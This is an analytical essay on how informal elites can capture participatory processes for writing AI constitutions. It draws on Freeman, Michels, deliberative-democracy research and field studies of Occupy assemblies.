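# Hidden informal power in participatory processes for setting AI values

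## What the processes are and what would count as capture

An AI constitution is a written statement of the values and rules that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a long one in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has maintained one called the Model Spec since 2024. Employees wrote most of both documents. But since 2023, AI companies, public bodies and volunteer groups have also run public input processes, which collect views from people outside a developer on how AI should behave. Such a process can be formally open to everyone and still leave the real decisions to a few people whom nobody chose to make them.

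### How a written principle reaches a model

Developers use a constitution mostly during training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against the written principles, so the developer relies less on people's ratings of answers (Fortune, 2026). For example, a principle might say that the model should not lecture adults about lawful choices. The developer asks the model a question, then shows it its draft answer with the principle and asks where the draft falls short and how to fix it. Training on many revised answers changes what the model writes when it isn't shown the principle. The model can also rank two answers by how well they fit the constitution, and further training then favours answers like the higher-ranked one. According to Anthropic, Claude produces such rankings, along with training documents about the constitution and sample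 conversations in which it is relevant. The company treats the constitution as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should agree with it.

A participant who gets a sentence into the text may still not change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons: training lags behind edits to the document, it can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, it never covers every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

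It still matters who writes, because the wording settles questions that have no technical answer. In one worked example in the Model Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and an answer that opens with ethical doubts counts as a violation. A committee of cancer nurses might well have labelled the two answers the other way round, and a more intelligent model could not have proved them wrong, because, as OpenAI itself says, intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. The intended readership matters too, because a lay participant will find it easier to judge a text written for people. OpenAI writes mainly for people, whereas Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is written primarily for the model and favours precision over accessibility.

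In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a worldwide public consultation, citing ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February 2026. She objects that a small internal team wrote Claude's current constitution, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) goes further in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, calling a world that runs on a few firms' models authoritarian in structure, whatever the intentions of the people in charge. Including outsiders answers these objections only if the whole group shapes the text, rather than just some of its members.

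### Five ways of bringing outsiders in

In a survey, people answer questions individually and the organisers analyse the replies. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Respondents never meet, so none of them can dominate the others. They also don't help write the sentences that the organisers derive from their answers.

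In online voting on statements, participants mark short statements with "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and can usually add their own. Organisers often supply the first statements, called seed statements, before the public joins. Warren County in Kentucky ran a month-long exercise of this type about its next 25 years. Stanger reports that nearly 8,000 residents took part and proposed 4,000 ideas. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used the same method to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans for a test model.

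Randomly selected assemblies are usually balanced by age, sex, income and region, and their members get time and information before they decide. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry used a text-message lottery to select 447 citizens to deliberate online about deepfake investment scams. Nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and the government wrote the members' concerns into anti-fraud legislation within months.

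An open drafting group admits anyone who turns up, and its members write the text themselves, in meetings or in a shared document. Rachel Powell's *You Just Won't Get Anything Done That Way* (2016) describes assemblies of this kind outside AI. Powell spent nine months with a protest group in the southeastern United States that she calls Occupy the City. Anyone present, including a first-time visitor, could take a role, join the speaking queue and help make decisions.

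Invited consultation gives the organiser more control than the other four processes do. The organiser picks people for their expertise or position, shows them a draft and writes the final text. Anthropic collected feedback from outside experts on its 2026 constitution, and it expects to consult specialists on later versions, in fields including law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

### Who might steer a drafting meeting

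A group's formal structure is the set of roles, rules and decision procedures that it states openly and applies to all its members. Informal power is influence over the group's decisions that no stated rule grants and that the group has no set way to withdraw. A facilitator is a person or AI system that runs a discussion, sets the speaking order, or summarises and drafts for the group. The sponsor is the body that commissions and pays for the process and decides what to do with its result.

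Suppose twelve volunteers meet online one evening to draft a clause on when, if ever, a chatbot should tell parents what their teenager has asked it. A developer sponsors the meeting. The stated decision rule is consensus, so a proposal passes when no participant maintains an objection. On the sign-up form, eight of the twelve wrote that the chatbot should not tell parents unless a life is at risk.

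The developer pays the facilitator, who puts three easier clauses first, so the group doesn't reach this one until twenty to ten. She calls on the people whose earlier remarks kept things moving, and she sums up the mood as broad support for involving parents. A barrister then talks fluently for six minutes. A school nurse who disagrees starts a sentence, loses the thread and says never mind. By half past ten, seven people have left for small children, early shifts or bed. One of the five who stay is a policy officer whose employer pays for her hours. She circulated a full draft at the weekend, when nobody else had time to write one, and her wording is on the screen. Nobody still in the call objects to it, and the chatbot may now inform parents "where appropriate".

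No one broke a rule, and everyone may have acted in good faith. The facilitator controlled the agenda and the summary, the barrister spoke fluently, and the policy officer was paid for the time. When a participatory process goes wrong, suspicion usually falls on those who run it, those who speak or write well, and those with resources to spare. These people often help one another without planning to. Free time is also a resource, even without a salary. The informal elite that Powell observed were mostly white, middle-class people without jobs, who could spend their days on the group's work.

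### A test that evidence can meet

The sociologist Robert Michels claimed in 1911 that every organisation ends up under the rule of a few. In "The Iron Law of What Again?" (2005), the sociologist Darcy Leach complained that scholars had argued over this "iron law of oligarchy" for almost a century without properly defining oligarchy. She defines it as a group in which a few members hold most of the authority or influence, hold it without legitimacy and are hard to remove. As a result, the minority generally gets what it wants, even against the majority's wishes, whether or not the majority voices them. Powell applies this definition to Occupy the City.

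Leach meant the definition to work for groups without an official hierarchy. Some earlier scholars had looked for oligarchy only in the formal structure, so they missed elites that operate outside it. Others had equated oligarchy with groups becoming more cautious, so they overlooked it in radical groups ruled by a clique. Leach argues that formal democratic rules are necessary for avoiding oligarchy but not sufficient.

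Real groups may or may not meet such a definition. In *Prefiguring the future or repeating the past*, Leach (2012) compared 12 German activist groups using two years of observation and 63 interviews. She found the militant Autonomen less prone to oligarchy than the groups from the nonviolence movement. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014), about online projects whose volunteers build a shared product, sets a stricter standard. A stable minority must dominate resources and policy, and the project's goals must also have shifted.

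Both standards suit bodies that last for years. An AI input process may run for a month, which gives an elite little time to dig in and goals little time to drift. What lasts is the text, and often the arrangement under which the same people run the next round. Capture is therefore best understood as a lasting state in which a minority's unauthorised influence changes outcomes against what the other participants would have chosen. Four questions turn that into something a researcher can check:

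1. Is the influence disproportionate? The researcher can compare a person's share of the accepted wording, the agenda items or the successful objections with that person's share of the membership. One volunteer in twelve wrote nearly all of the clause on teenagers.
2. Is it unauthorised? If the group had elected the policy officer to write a draft, her draft would be formal power. Nobody elected her.
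3. Can the group remove it? There should be a working way to replace a facilitator, correct a summary or reopen a text, and preferably a case in which somebody used it. Among the signs of oligarchy that Powell takes from Leach are a lack of turnover among leaders, minority control of resources and low participation in governance.
4. Did it change the result? This calls for a comparison: private polls before and after the discussion, a parallel group with another facilitator, or a trail of drafts that shows who altered what.

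A process is captured only if the answer to the question about removal is "no" and the answer to every other question is "yes". The invented meeting meets part of this standard in one evening, but if the seven who left early can reopen the clause next week, and do, the process has not been captured.

Evidence that the result changed is the hardest to get, because discussion is supposed to change minds. Many of the 447 Taiwanese citizens began by favouring mandatory transparency for platforms' algorithms, and support fell by 27.5 points after they had weighed the trade-offs. Good deliberation or a slanted briefing could have caused the drop, and the drop alone doesn't show which. The same problem arises with the eight volunteers who began on the teenagers' side. If all eight still take that side in a private poll the next morning, the clause went against them. If only three do, the barrister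 may have had the better argument, and only a second group with a different facilitator and first draft could show how far the result depended on who ran the evening.

Sponsors complicate the question of authorisation. A developer may announce at the start that it will read the result and then decide for itself. One can object to this, as Stanger objects to private firms making decisions of constitutional weight, but the power is openly declared and so is not informal. It would be informal if the developer promised to adopt the text and its staff then quietly rewrote it. Whether anyone could stop the staff is a separate question. Stanger's cautionary case is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 to rule on content decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board, and she concludes that a company that creates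 its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

Unequal talking time is what observers of meetings notice most readily, but it bears only on disproportion and is a poor measure even of that. The barrister who spoke for six minutes may have persuaded nobody, and the policy officer could have written the clause without speaking all evening. A group may also want an unequal discussion. Occupy the City used a "progressive stack", a stated rule that let members of marginalised groups speak first. Powell also reports that friendly facilitators let some members jump the queue and talk at length while signalling others to wrap up, which no rule allowed. Talking times could be the same in both cases. Even the queue-jumping would not count as capture without evidence that it changed decisions.

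### Formal at some steps, discretionary at others

Few AI processes are literally structureless, and Jo Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that no human group can be. AI processes usually have formal rules at some steps and unstated discretion at others. At OpenAI, any staff member may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, which is a clear rule about access. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates, but that phrase doesn't specify who belongs to the set or how many of them must agree. Public feedback arrives through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather it, and somebody has to judge which feedback warrants an edit. An article in Lawfare similarly notes that it remains to be seen whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have meaningful authority to amend it.

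In online voting, too, the software can count every vote alike while people choose the seed statements, decide which submissions to leave out and turn the winning statements into principles that can be used to train a model. An auditor who checked only the count would find nothing wrong, even if the choice of seed statements had determined the outcome.

So anyone checking for capture has to ask the four questions about each step separately: commissioning the process, admitting participants, setting the agenda, running the discussion, summarising it, deciding, and carrying the result into training. In the meeting about teenagers, the consensus rule worked exactly as written, but no rule covered the order of the agenda, the summary or the weekend draft. A rule for one of these might only have moved the advantage elsewhere. If the group had banned drafts before the meeting, for example, the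 policy officer would have lost her head start, but the facilitator's summary would probably have counted for more.

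## Theories of how unstructured groups acquire leaders

The debate over whether rules remove an advantage or only move it is much older than efforts to set values for AI models. Freeman blamed hidden elites on a lack of rules, while Michels, writing sixty years earlier, blamed organisation itself. Other critics suspect that group discussion favours the same people whatever the rules are.

### How friends end up in charge

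Freeman helped found Chicago's first women's liberation group in 1967 and gave the earliest version of her essay as a talk in Mississippi in May 1970. Much of the movement then consisted of "rap groups", in which a few women met to talk about their lives, and many members treated the absence of leaders and rules as a principle. Freeman thought this suited talking but caused trouble when groups took on specific work and kept the same form.

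Freeman argues that members of a group differ in talent, temperament and background, so once they deal with one another regularly, some of them acquire more tasks, resources and influence. A group that refuses to write rules down will still form habits about who decides. Only the people who know these habits can use them, and everyone else is left confused or suspicious. Freeman adds that the strongest defenders of structurelessness are usually the most powerful members, whether or not they know that they are powerful.

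Jo Freeman defines an elite as a small group with power over a larger group to which it belongs, usually without direct responsibility to that group and often without its knowledge or consent. On this definition, no individual can be an elite, however famous. An elite is normally a set of friends who also happen to be active in the same cause, and it can form without a plot. The friends see one another socially, share values and consult one another about decisions. If the larger group has no regular way of passing on information, these friendships are the only channel, and the friends begin to form the group's opinion before it meets.

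An observer can see this happening when friends listen closely to one another, interrupt each other less, repeat one another's points and give way amiably. They can make decisions without the approval of outsiders, who have to stay on good terms with them. Some groups contain two such networks. Freeman considers this healthy if there are formal offices to compete for, because the other members can then choose between the rivals. *Union Democracy* (1956) had made a similar argument about a printers' union with two parties.

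Entry to the circle depends on background, personality and free time, and Freeman complains that competence and dedication to feminism don't count. In the movement's early days a woman usually had to be married, and in many cities her husband had to belong to the New Left, the radical movement of the 1960s, because its men had the mailing lists, printing presses and contacts. Being too old or committed to a career marked a woman as an outsider. A founding member did best to bring her friends, while a latecomer had to cultivate a respected insider and hope for an invitation. All this takes time that a woman with a full-time job doesn't have, which is why Freeman calls formal procedures "a boon to the overworked person". The twelve volunteers who drafted a clause about teenagers had too little time for most of this networking, but a drafting group that meets weekly for a year has enough.

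Members cannot vote the friends out as they could a treasurer, because nobody appointed them. Freeman writes, "Their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away." Many insiders do behave responsibly, if only to keep their influence, but the group cannot compel them to. Leach's definition of oligarchy includes leaders being hard to remove.

Outsiders can also give a group leaders it never chose. Freeman knows of only three ways to find out what a large group thinks: a vote, a survey, or spokespeople whom the group selects at a meeting. The women's movement used none of them to communicate with the public. Reporters who wanted its position therefore went to women who had already attracted public attention, and treated them as representatives even when they denied it. Because the movement hadn't chosen these women, it couldn't remove them. Other members attacked them as "stars". Some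 of the stars left the movement, and others stopped feeling answerable to it. An AI company that wants to hear from "the community" but finds no elected representatives is in much the same position as those reporters.

### When a group can do without rules

Freeman grants that some unstructured groups work well, and finds that these groups nearly always meet four conditions. They have a narrow task, such as running a conference or putting out a newspaper, which determines what needs doing and when. They are small and homogeneous, so members understand words in the same way. Their members communicate constantly, which limits the group to about five people, or to 10 or 15 if it consists of overlapping subgroups. They also specialise little, so more than one person can do each job.

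An open group that drafts values for an AI model might meet the condition about the task, but it would probably not meet the one about homogeneity, since the process is open in order to bring in people who differ.

Unstructured groups that function poorly tend to lose direction. Members with nothing to do start criticising one another's personalities, and organised factions can easily take over. Freeman thinks the most vulnerable groups are those with neither formal rules nor a well-developed informal circle. Breaking up the informal circle may therefore remove a group's only protection against takeover by a better-organised one.

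Freeman doesn't want to copy conventional hierarchies. She proposes seven principles:

- Delegation: the group chooses specific people for specific tasks by a democratic procedure, because people who drift into a job don't do it dependably.
- Responsibility: whoever holds authority answers to those who conferred it, and the group has the final say.
- Distribution: as many people as is reasonable hold some authority, so each has to consult others and more of them learn new skills.
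- Rotation: jobs change hands before anyone comes to regard them as property, but not so quickly that nobody learns to do them well.
- Allocation of tasks by ability: skill, interest and responsibility decide who does what, and popularity does not. Newcomers learn through something like an apprenticeship.
- Diffusion of information: everyone gets the news as often as possible, since information is power.
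- Access to resources: no member monopolises something that the group needs, such as a husband's printing press. Skills count as resources too, so those who have them should teach them.

Freeman doesn't claim that her principles would abolish informal power. She expects formal structure to keep groups of friends from dominating outright and to give other members a way to challenge them. Her argument is strongest when she limits it to this modest claim. She points to the professions, where women had fought for formal selection procedures as a defence against "old school" networks. Those procedures had made discrimination harder but had not ended it. For the women's movement, she relies on experience and observation, and doesn't compare groups that followed her principles with groups that didn't.

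### Rules that lapse

Michels had already watched a movement try several of these remedies. He knew the German Social Democratic Party best. It was the first socialist party with a million members, and he belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In *Oligarchy* (1966), a reprint of long passages from his book, he describes the early leagues of Italian farmworkers. A leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and a representative needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating with employers. Anyone could inspect the accounts, partly so that every member could learn bookkeeping and be able to take over. Many early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

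Michels thought such practices faded because organisations grew larger and their work more complicated. Ten thousand members can't meet often enough to run their own affairs, so they delegate. Once the delegates' duties require oratory and specialist knowledge, choosing people by lot no longer works, and the organisation starts to train officials. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906. Of 141 students whom Michels sorted by career, 52 were established employees of the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course finished, and 40 went back to manual work.

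Expertise makes leaders hard to replace, and Michels regards this as the main source of their power. They can exploit it by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after falling out with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Experienced politicians also know when to propose a motion and how to word the question. In parts of Germany, local leaders took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, and the members rarely objected or even noticed. Michels thinks most people grumble now and then but are delighted that somebody else will look after things.

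Freeman wants rules so that members can hold the powerful to account. Michels expects those rules to decay. When a movement passes laws to control its leaders, he writes, "it is the laws which gradually weaken, and not the leaders". His theory is strong because it applies even to well-run bodies with elections and open books, where nobody need intend any harm. The rules weaken because the group can't do without its leaders' competence. This dependence also puts two of Freeman's principles in conflict. If only two volunteers understand how a developer turns a written principle into training data, the group can allocate that job by ability or rotate it widely, but not both. Apprenticeships ease the conflict only if people learn faster than the work gets harder.

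Michels is less convincing when he deals with contrary evidence. If leaders give in to the members, he calls their submission feigned. If members act against their leaders' wishes, he nearly always blames a misunderstanding. This makes his law hard to refute. He is also inconsistent about loose groups, writing in one place that the anarchists have no regular leaders and in another that oligarchy affects every organisation, "be it socialist or even anarchist". Jacobin accepts a narrower claim, that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries, which can be tested against evidence. Michels thought education and the habit of criticism could at least lessen oligarchy, since a democratic movement produces some people who never tire of asking why.

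### Trust in place of rules

Cathy Levine's reply to Freeman, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the first issue of the magazine Black Rose, argues that Freeman misjudged small groups. In a large organisation, Levine says, each member is a cog who spends her energy competing to have her view recognised, and the smartest and wittiest win. She thinks a small group can use what each person has to offer. She attributes any lack of direction in the women's movement to the lack of a strategy, which more structure would not supply.

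Cathy Levine traces the dominance of elites to how people handle insecurity. Some become aggressive and others go quiet, and the aggressive ones rule. She argues that people who trust one another can learn to recognise these differences in style, then appreciate and work with them. In the meantime, groups should avoid situations that turn style into power. Her main example is the meeting, which she thinks rewards people who are aggressive, charismatic and articulate, and who are "almost always male".

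This exposes a gap in Freeman's list, because none of the seven principles governs how people talk to one another. In the meeting about teenagers, the school nurse who lost her thread was entitled to continue. Someone who knew her might have waited or asked what she had been about to say, which an elected chair with a rotating term might not have done.

Cathy Levine would build the movement "on the model of friendships", but in Freeman's account friendships leave some members outside. Levine doesn't explain what happens to a woman the others never come to like, or how fifty small groups would agree on one text. She gives no example of a group in which trust had evened out influence. Evidence on that came later, from fieldwork such as Jane Mansbridge's and Francesca Polletta's. Trust also takes time to grow, and most public input processes bring strangers together for a few hours.

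### Who gets believed

Her complaint about meetings has a counterpart in political theory. Deliberative democrats hold that collective decisions should rest on an open exchange of reasons as well as a count of preferences. Lynn Sanders attacked this ideal in "Against Deliberation" (1997). In passages that Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies, quotes on his blog, she objects that calls for rational and moderate talk favour citizens who already talk that way, and shut out speech that is impassioned or comes from a particular interest. Her deeper objection is that listeners may ignore some people however good their reasons are and however well they express them, and "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". If she is right, neither training in argument nor better rules of debate will address the problem.

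Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which they take part but others discount what they say because of how they speak. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, sets out Young's reasons for distrusting the ideal of cool, neutral speech. A dispassionate tone can disguise self-interest, and the people accused of lacking neutrality mostly come from less powerful groups. Rhetoric can also do good, because a speaker who wants to move particular listeners has to attend to what they need. Young devoted a section of her book *Inclusion and Democracy* to greeting, arguing that people must acknowledge those they hope to persuade.

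In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of the same book, Young also argues that a search for the common good often favours dominant groups, because their concerns pass for everyone's while other people's look like special interests. People in different social positions know different things about how a policy works, so a group that asks them to set their differences aside loses some of that knowledge. A well-meaning facilitator can cause this by repeatedly steering a meeting back to "what we all share".

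Status characteristics theory explains why listeners discount some speakers. The sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch set it out in a 1972 paper. It applies to groups whose members share a task and need to consider one another's opinions. At first, members judge whose suggestions to follow largely by visible differences such as sex, race, education or occupation, because they know little else about one another. If the wider society considers people on one side of such a difference more competent, members expect better ideas from them, even on an unrelated task, unless something shows them that the difference is irrelevant. They then give those people more chances to speak, rate their contributions more highly and yield to them in disagreements. Their resulting influence looks like proof of ability. Low-status members often share these expectations and hold back, so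 the pattern can arise without conscious prejudice.

Later work expressed this as an equation for two people who disagree. The probability that one of them sticks to her own answer is m + q(e₁ − e₂), where e₁ is the competence expected of her, e₂ is the competence expected of her partner, m is the baseline probability when the two expectations are equal, and q measures how strongly expectations affect behaviour.

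Research on juries fits the theory fairly well. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) reviews studies, mostly of mock juries, in which the foreperson was almost always a man and usually had more education, a higher income and a higher-status job than the other jurors. More-educated jurors talked more but contributed only slightly more facts, and jurors who made more remarks had more influence. These findings are correlations, so some talkative jurors may simply have had better arguments.

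### The deliberative democrats' reply

Many deliberative democrats accepted Young's point about style and widened what they count as a contribution. They answered the concern about influence with data. Siu analysed five Deliberative Polls in the United States, covering 1,474 people in 99 small groups. Nationally representative samples discussed foreign policy, elections, or health care and education, questioned experts, and gave their opinions before and after. Four of the polls took place online by voice, with moderators who could mute speakers and reorder the queue.

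Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they spoke. Differences by income, age and race followed no consistent pattern, and in the discussions of health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 13 for white participants. Siu then checked whether each group's opinions had moved towards those of its more privileged members. If privilege made no difference, about half of the groups should have moved that way. On average, 51.5% moved towards men's opinions, 52.6% towards those of people with higher incomes, 54.2% towards those of graduates and 48.4% towards those of white participants. People who talked more did not significantly shift others towards their views. The less privileged also argued no less well, since groups with more non-white or less-educated members gave more reasons for their statements.

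These results count heavily against the claim that discussion always amplifies privilege, but they don't show that it never does. Siu scored each group only as moving closer or further away, so a large shift counted the same as a tiny one, and in one of the polls 71% of groups moved towards the graduates' opinions. The measure also concerns private opinions. Participants weren't working from anyone's draft, and a person can keep her opinion while her group adopts somebody else's wording. The moderators who kept the discussion balanced had powers over the speaking queue that a partisan moderator could abuse.

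Peter Levine takes Sanders's worries seriously and grants that privileged people may be good at giving reasons. But he argues that it is also a mark of privilege to feel no need to give any, and that ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not supply them. On that view, participants in a public input process should want more deliberation from the sponsor, who can otherwise set their text aside without explanation. Pottle, in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, adds to the critics' case a problem that better moderation can't solve. If the concepts people bring to a debate mostly reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, others will struggle to make themselves understood even under the fairest rules.

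### Where the predictions part

The theories overlap a good deal. All of them can explain a group in which a few articulate friends run everything, but they make different predictions in more specific situations.

Strangers who meet once, without a moderator, to write something together have no time to form the friendships Freeman describes. Status characteristics theory still implies that a ranking based on education, occupation and sex will emerge during that meeting. The theory would be in doubt if influence over the text were unrelated to all three traits, or if the ranking stayed just as steep after members saw clear evidence that the traits had no bearing on the task.

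Suppose a group of eight meets for a year without formal rules. Cathy Levine would expect influence to even out as trust grows, while Freeman would expect it to settle on a circle of friends with time to spare. A researcher could compare each member's share of the accepted wording in the first month and the twelfth. If most of the wording came from fewer members by the end, that would count against Levine. If the shares evened out and members with full-time jobs kept theirs, Freeman would be wrong about that group, at least if it was too varied or its work too specialised to meet her four conditions.

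Freeman predicts that if an established group adopts her seven principles, the old circle's share of decisions will fall and members will sometimes overrule or replace an office-holder. Michels predicts that within a few years the rotation of tasks will exist only on paper, and sooner where the work is more technical. He also claims that leaders who stay united always defeat the members, which is unusually easy to test. One well-documented defeat of a united leadership would refute that claim, and regular defeats in a large organisation with difficult work would also refute the weaker claim that united leaders tend to win.

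To test these competing views of deliberation, researchers could randomly assign people to groups with or without a trained moderator and a speaking queue, poll them privately before and after, and have each group write a joint text. Sanders's argument implies that both the opinions and the texts will drift towards the advantaged members' views in either condition. Deliberative democrats expect little or no drift in the moderated groups. If the texts in those groups drifted while opinions did not, Siu's findings would stand, but they would give people running a drafting process little reassurance about the text it produces.

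## Field studies of consensus-based movements

Friendships and habits take months to form, so observers who joined a group and stayed are best placed to test Freeman's argument against those of her critics. Several have done this in groups that decided by consensus or felt strong pressure to agree. They could see who talked to whom before a meeting and who stopped coming, which a group's minutes rarely record.

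### When unequal influence does harm

Jane Mansbridge's *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980) studies two small American democracies. One was the town meeting of a Vermont community she called Selby, where residents gathered to settle local business themselves. The other was Helpline, an urban crisis centre whose 41 employees shared in running it. Mansbridge observed both, read their documents and used questionnaires.

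Participation was unequal in both places. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile of her work, *Jane J. Mansbridge*, reports that the inequalities followed much the same lines of class, gender, race and length of residence as in representative democracies. Status characteristics theory would predict the effects of class, gender and race. The effect of length of residence also fits Freeman's account, in which latecomers needed an established friend to gain influence. But a long-standing resident might have influence because she has friends at the meeting or because her neighbours assume she knows more, and an observer can't always tell which.

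Mansbridge then asks when such inequality does harm. She distinguishes "unitary" democracy, which suits people whose interests largely coincide, from "adversary" democracy, which suits people whose interests conflict. She argues that people need equal power mainly to protect themselves from one another. If everyone wants the same thing, whoever decides will serve the others' interests along with her own, and consensus is a sensible way to find the best option. If interests conflict, a vote at least counts each person's interest equally and shows how many people lost.

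A group drafting rules for a chatbot will probably encounter both shared and conflicting interests in one evening. Nobody in the group gains if the chatbot invents court cases, so if a lawyer writes the rule against it alone, the others lose nothing and may be grateful. But parents and teenagers disagree about whether the chatbot should report teenagers' questions to their parents, and a lawyer who dominates that discussion decides which of them gets their way.

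Consensus can hide who lost. A majority vote of seven to five records that five people disagreed. Under consensus, the same five have to object out loud, often to people they will see again, and if they stay silent, the record shows agreement. The Scholars Strategy Network profile reports that fear of conflict and pressure for consensus biased decisions in predictable ways. The decision rule alone can't explain the pressure in Selby, because town meetings normally decide by majority vote and neighbours have their own reasons to avoid an open quarrel.

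Consensus is most likely to conceal a conflict when some members stand to lose, objecting is public and uncomfortable, and the group treats silence as consent. A secret ballot before the final call for objections would reveal many of these conflicts. Changing the formal decision rule might also help, and experiments have tested this by comparing unanimity with majority rule.

### Friends and newcomers

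Unlike Selby's residents, activists choose their company. Francesca Polletta's *Freedom Is an Endless Meeting* (2002) traces participatory democracy through twentieth-century American movements, drawing on more than a hundred interviews with activists. Her cases include Depression-era labour educators and people who registered voters in Mississippi. Because the book is mostly history, she judged influence largely from what participants remembered, not from meetings she attended.

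Polletta noticed that activists modelled their democracies on relationships they already knew, such as friendship, teaching and religious fellowship. Friendship gave a new group trust, respect and care, which let members argue for hours without rules. It also made groups exclusive and averse to rules, and participatory groups often split over these problems. A newcomer doesn't become the founders' friend just by attending meetings. If she asks for a written procedure so that she can take part on equal terms, the founders may take this as an accusation that they don't trust each other.

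Freeman described friendship as a channel for information and influence. Polletta sees it also as an idea of how members ought to behave, which helps explain why people who sincerely want equality resist the rules that might bring it. She attributes the fragility of participatory groups less to inefficiency or inequity than to the gap between their democratic commitments and such ideas of how members should treat one another. Cathy Levine was therefore right that friendship can sustain a small group, but it becomes a barrier when the group tries to grow.

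Polletta is sympathetic to participatory democracy and argues against the view that it is a fine idea that doesn't work. Her account of its failings is more credible because they are awkward for her argument. But interviews conducted years later can miss the people who would know most about being shut out, because those who attended twice and gave up are harder to find than those who stayed.

Activists' reasons for using consensus have also changed over time. *Why consensus?*, by Polletta and Hoban, compares three periods. Radical pacifists in the 1940s valued cooperative organisation because it sustained committed members through political repression. Polletta and Hoban also interviewed thirty present-day leftist activists, who saw meetings as a chance to deal with widespread inequalities that no rule creates and few people admit to. Occupy is a useful test because its organisers expected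 hidden hierarchies and came with tools for preventing them.

### The assembly and the meeting before it

Occupy Wall Street protesters camped in Zuccotti Park, in lower Manhattan, from 17 September to 15 November 2011. Anyone could join the daily General Assembly and share in its decisions. Speakers put their names on a list called the stack. Listeners wiggled their fingers upwards to agree or downwards to disagree, and anyone could stop a proposal by crossing their arms. Common Dreams (2011) reported that facilitators rotated regularly and that anyone could take facilitation training.

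A small group had settled most of Occupy Wall Street's practices before the crowd arrived. Hammond (2015), in *The Anarchism of Occupy Wall Street*, reconstructs the movement's ideals from interviews, documents and observation in the park. Some people left an August planning meeting, run mainly by members of the Workers World party, because they found it domineering and scripted, and they met in a nearby park instead. People with experience of earlier protest movements formed a "process group" there, and the new assembly adopted consensus. At one of the first assemblies, participants decided to have no contact with the police. Hammond concludes that the core organisers, especially the earliest, set the tone of the occupation, and that less involved supporters had no distinct effect on its practice or course.

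Each evening's assembly also depended on preparation. At four o'clock one afternoon, the writer Jeremy Brecher went to a facilitators' meeting at a nearby church-run drop-in centre. He found 25 to 30 people crowded into a conference room to plan that night's assembly, and several of them shared the role of chair. The meeting was open, and nobody was giving orders. But most of the hundreds of people who came to the assembly weren't at the planning meeting, and anyone with an ordinary job would have found it hard to be there at four.

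The assembly's own rules were strict. Zephyr Teachout's *Legalism and devolution of power in the public sphere* (2012) describes several months she spent in the nightly assemblies, the legal working group and the Spokes Council, where representatives of the working groups met and took charge of project funds. People could speak only from the stack, for two minutes, on a topic already on the agenda. They could say whether they supported a proposal only during one set period, and a new proposal had to go through a committee first. After one discussion of how much bail money was available, members argued at length about whether to reopen the discussion, repeatedly citing precedent.

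Teachout suggests that commitment to an equal voice may produce this legalism, because a group anxious not to marginalise anyone writes rules against doing so. The rules then give an advantage to whoever knows them best, and a committee that screens proposals can have more influence than anyone giving a two-minute speech. But Teachout doesn't record who won the procedural arguments, so her essay shows that the occupation created a new source of power but not who benefited from it. The essay is also a personal reflection by a participant who worked on a legal brief about the park's status.

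Donors gave the Occupy assembly more than $700,000. It had no mechanism for managing such a sum, so it handed out funds as working groups asked for them. After the eviction from the park, Ben Cohen of Ben & Jerry's offered to pay for large projects through a foundation and reserved a leading role for himself in choosing the recipients. One organiser complained that the funders were hiring people away from Occupy. Some occupiers took the money anyway, and the assembly's procedures could not have stopped them because the donor now decided who received it.

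Hammond also describes how less powerful participants changed a draft of the occupation's declaration. The draft referred to groups "formerly divided", and the phrase was removed after feminists and people of colour objected that the divisions persisted. The most visible activists were white men, but they evidently didn't control all of the wording. The assembly could also overrule a working group, as it did when it voted down a proposal that Occupy endorse specific demands. Hammond says he set out to describe the movement's ideals, not to criticise its shortfalls, and may therefore understate how hierarchical it was.

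Even Graeber (2012), the movement's best-known theorist, accepted in *On transparency, leadership, and participation* that hidden informal power had developed in the early feminist groups Freeman described once they grew beyond about a dozen people. He listed time, energy, experience, resources, charisma and caring more about a project among the things that push some people towards the centre. Most of these aren't faults, which makes it harder for a group to object to them.

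### Nine months in one camp

Powell provides the most detailed account of how informal power works in these movements. She logged 600 hours with Occupy the City, recorded and transcribed its assemblies, and interviewed 20 participants. About 1,500 people came to the opening rally. A core of 20 to 50 then did most of the work, and by the end of her fieldwork only about five people attended regularly. She judged influence from who spoke, whose proposals others helped with, who controlled money and information, and what members told her about these things.

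Members had copied their procedure from Occupy Wall Street's live video stream. At first, facilitators opened each assembly by explaining about a dozen hand signals, which could easily take five minutes. They dropped the explanation after a couple of months, assuming everybody knew the signals by then. One woman in her fifties, the kind of person the rules were meant to protect, told Powell that she never learned the signals properly, felt belittled when she got something wrong, and couldn't find her voice in the meetings.

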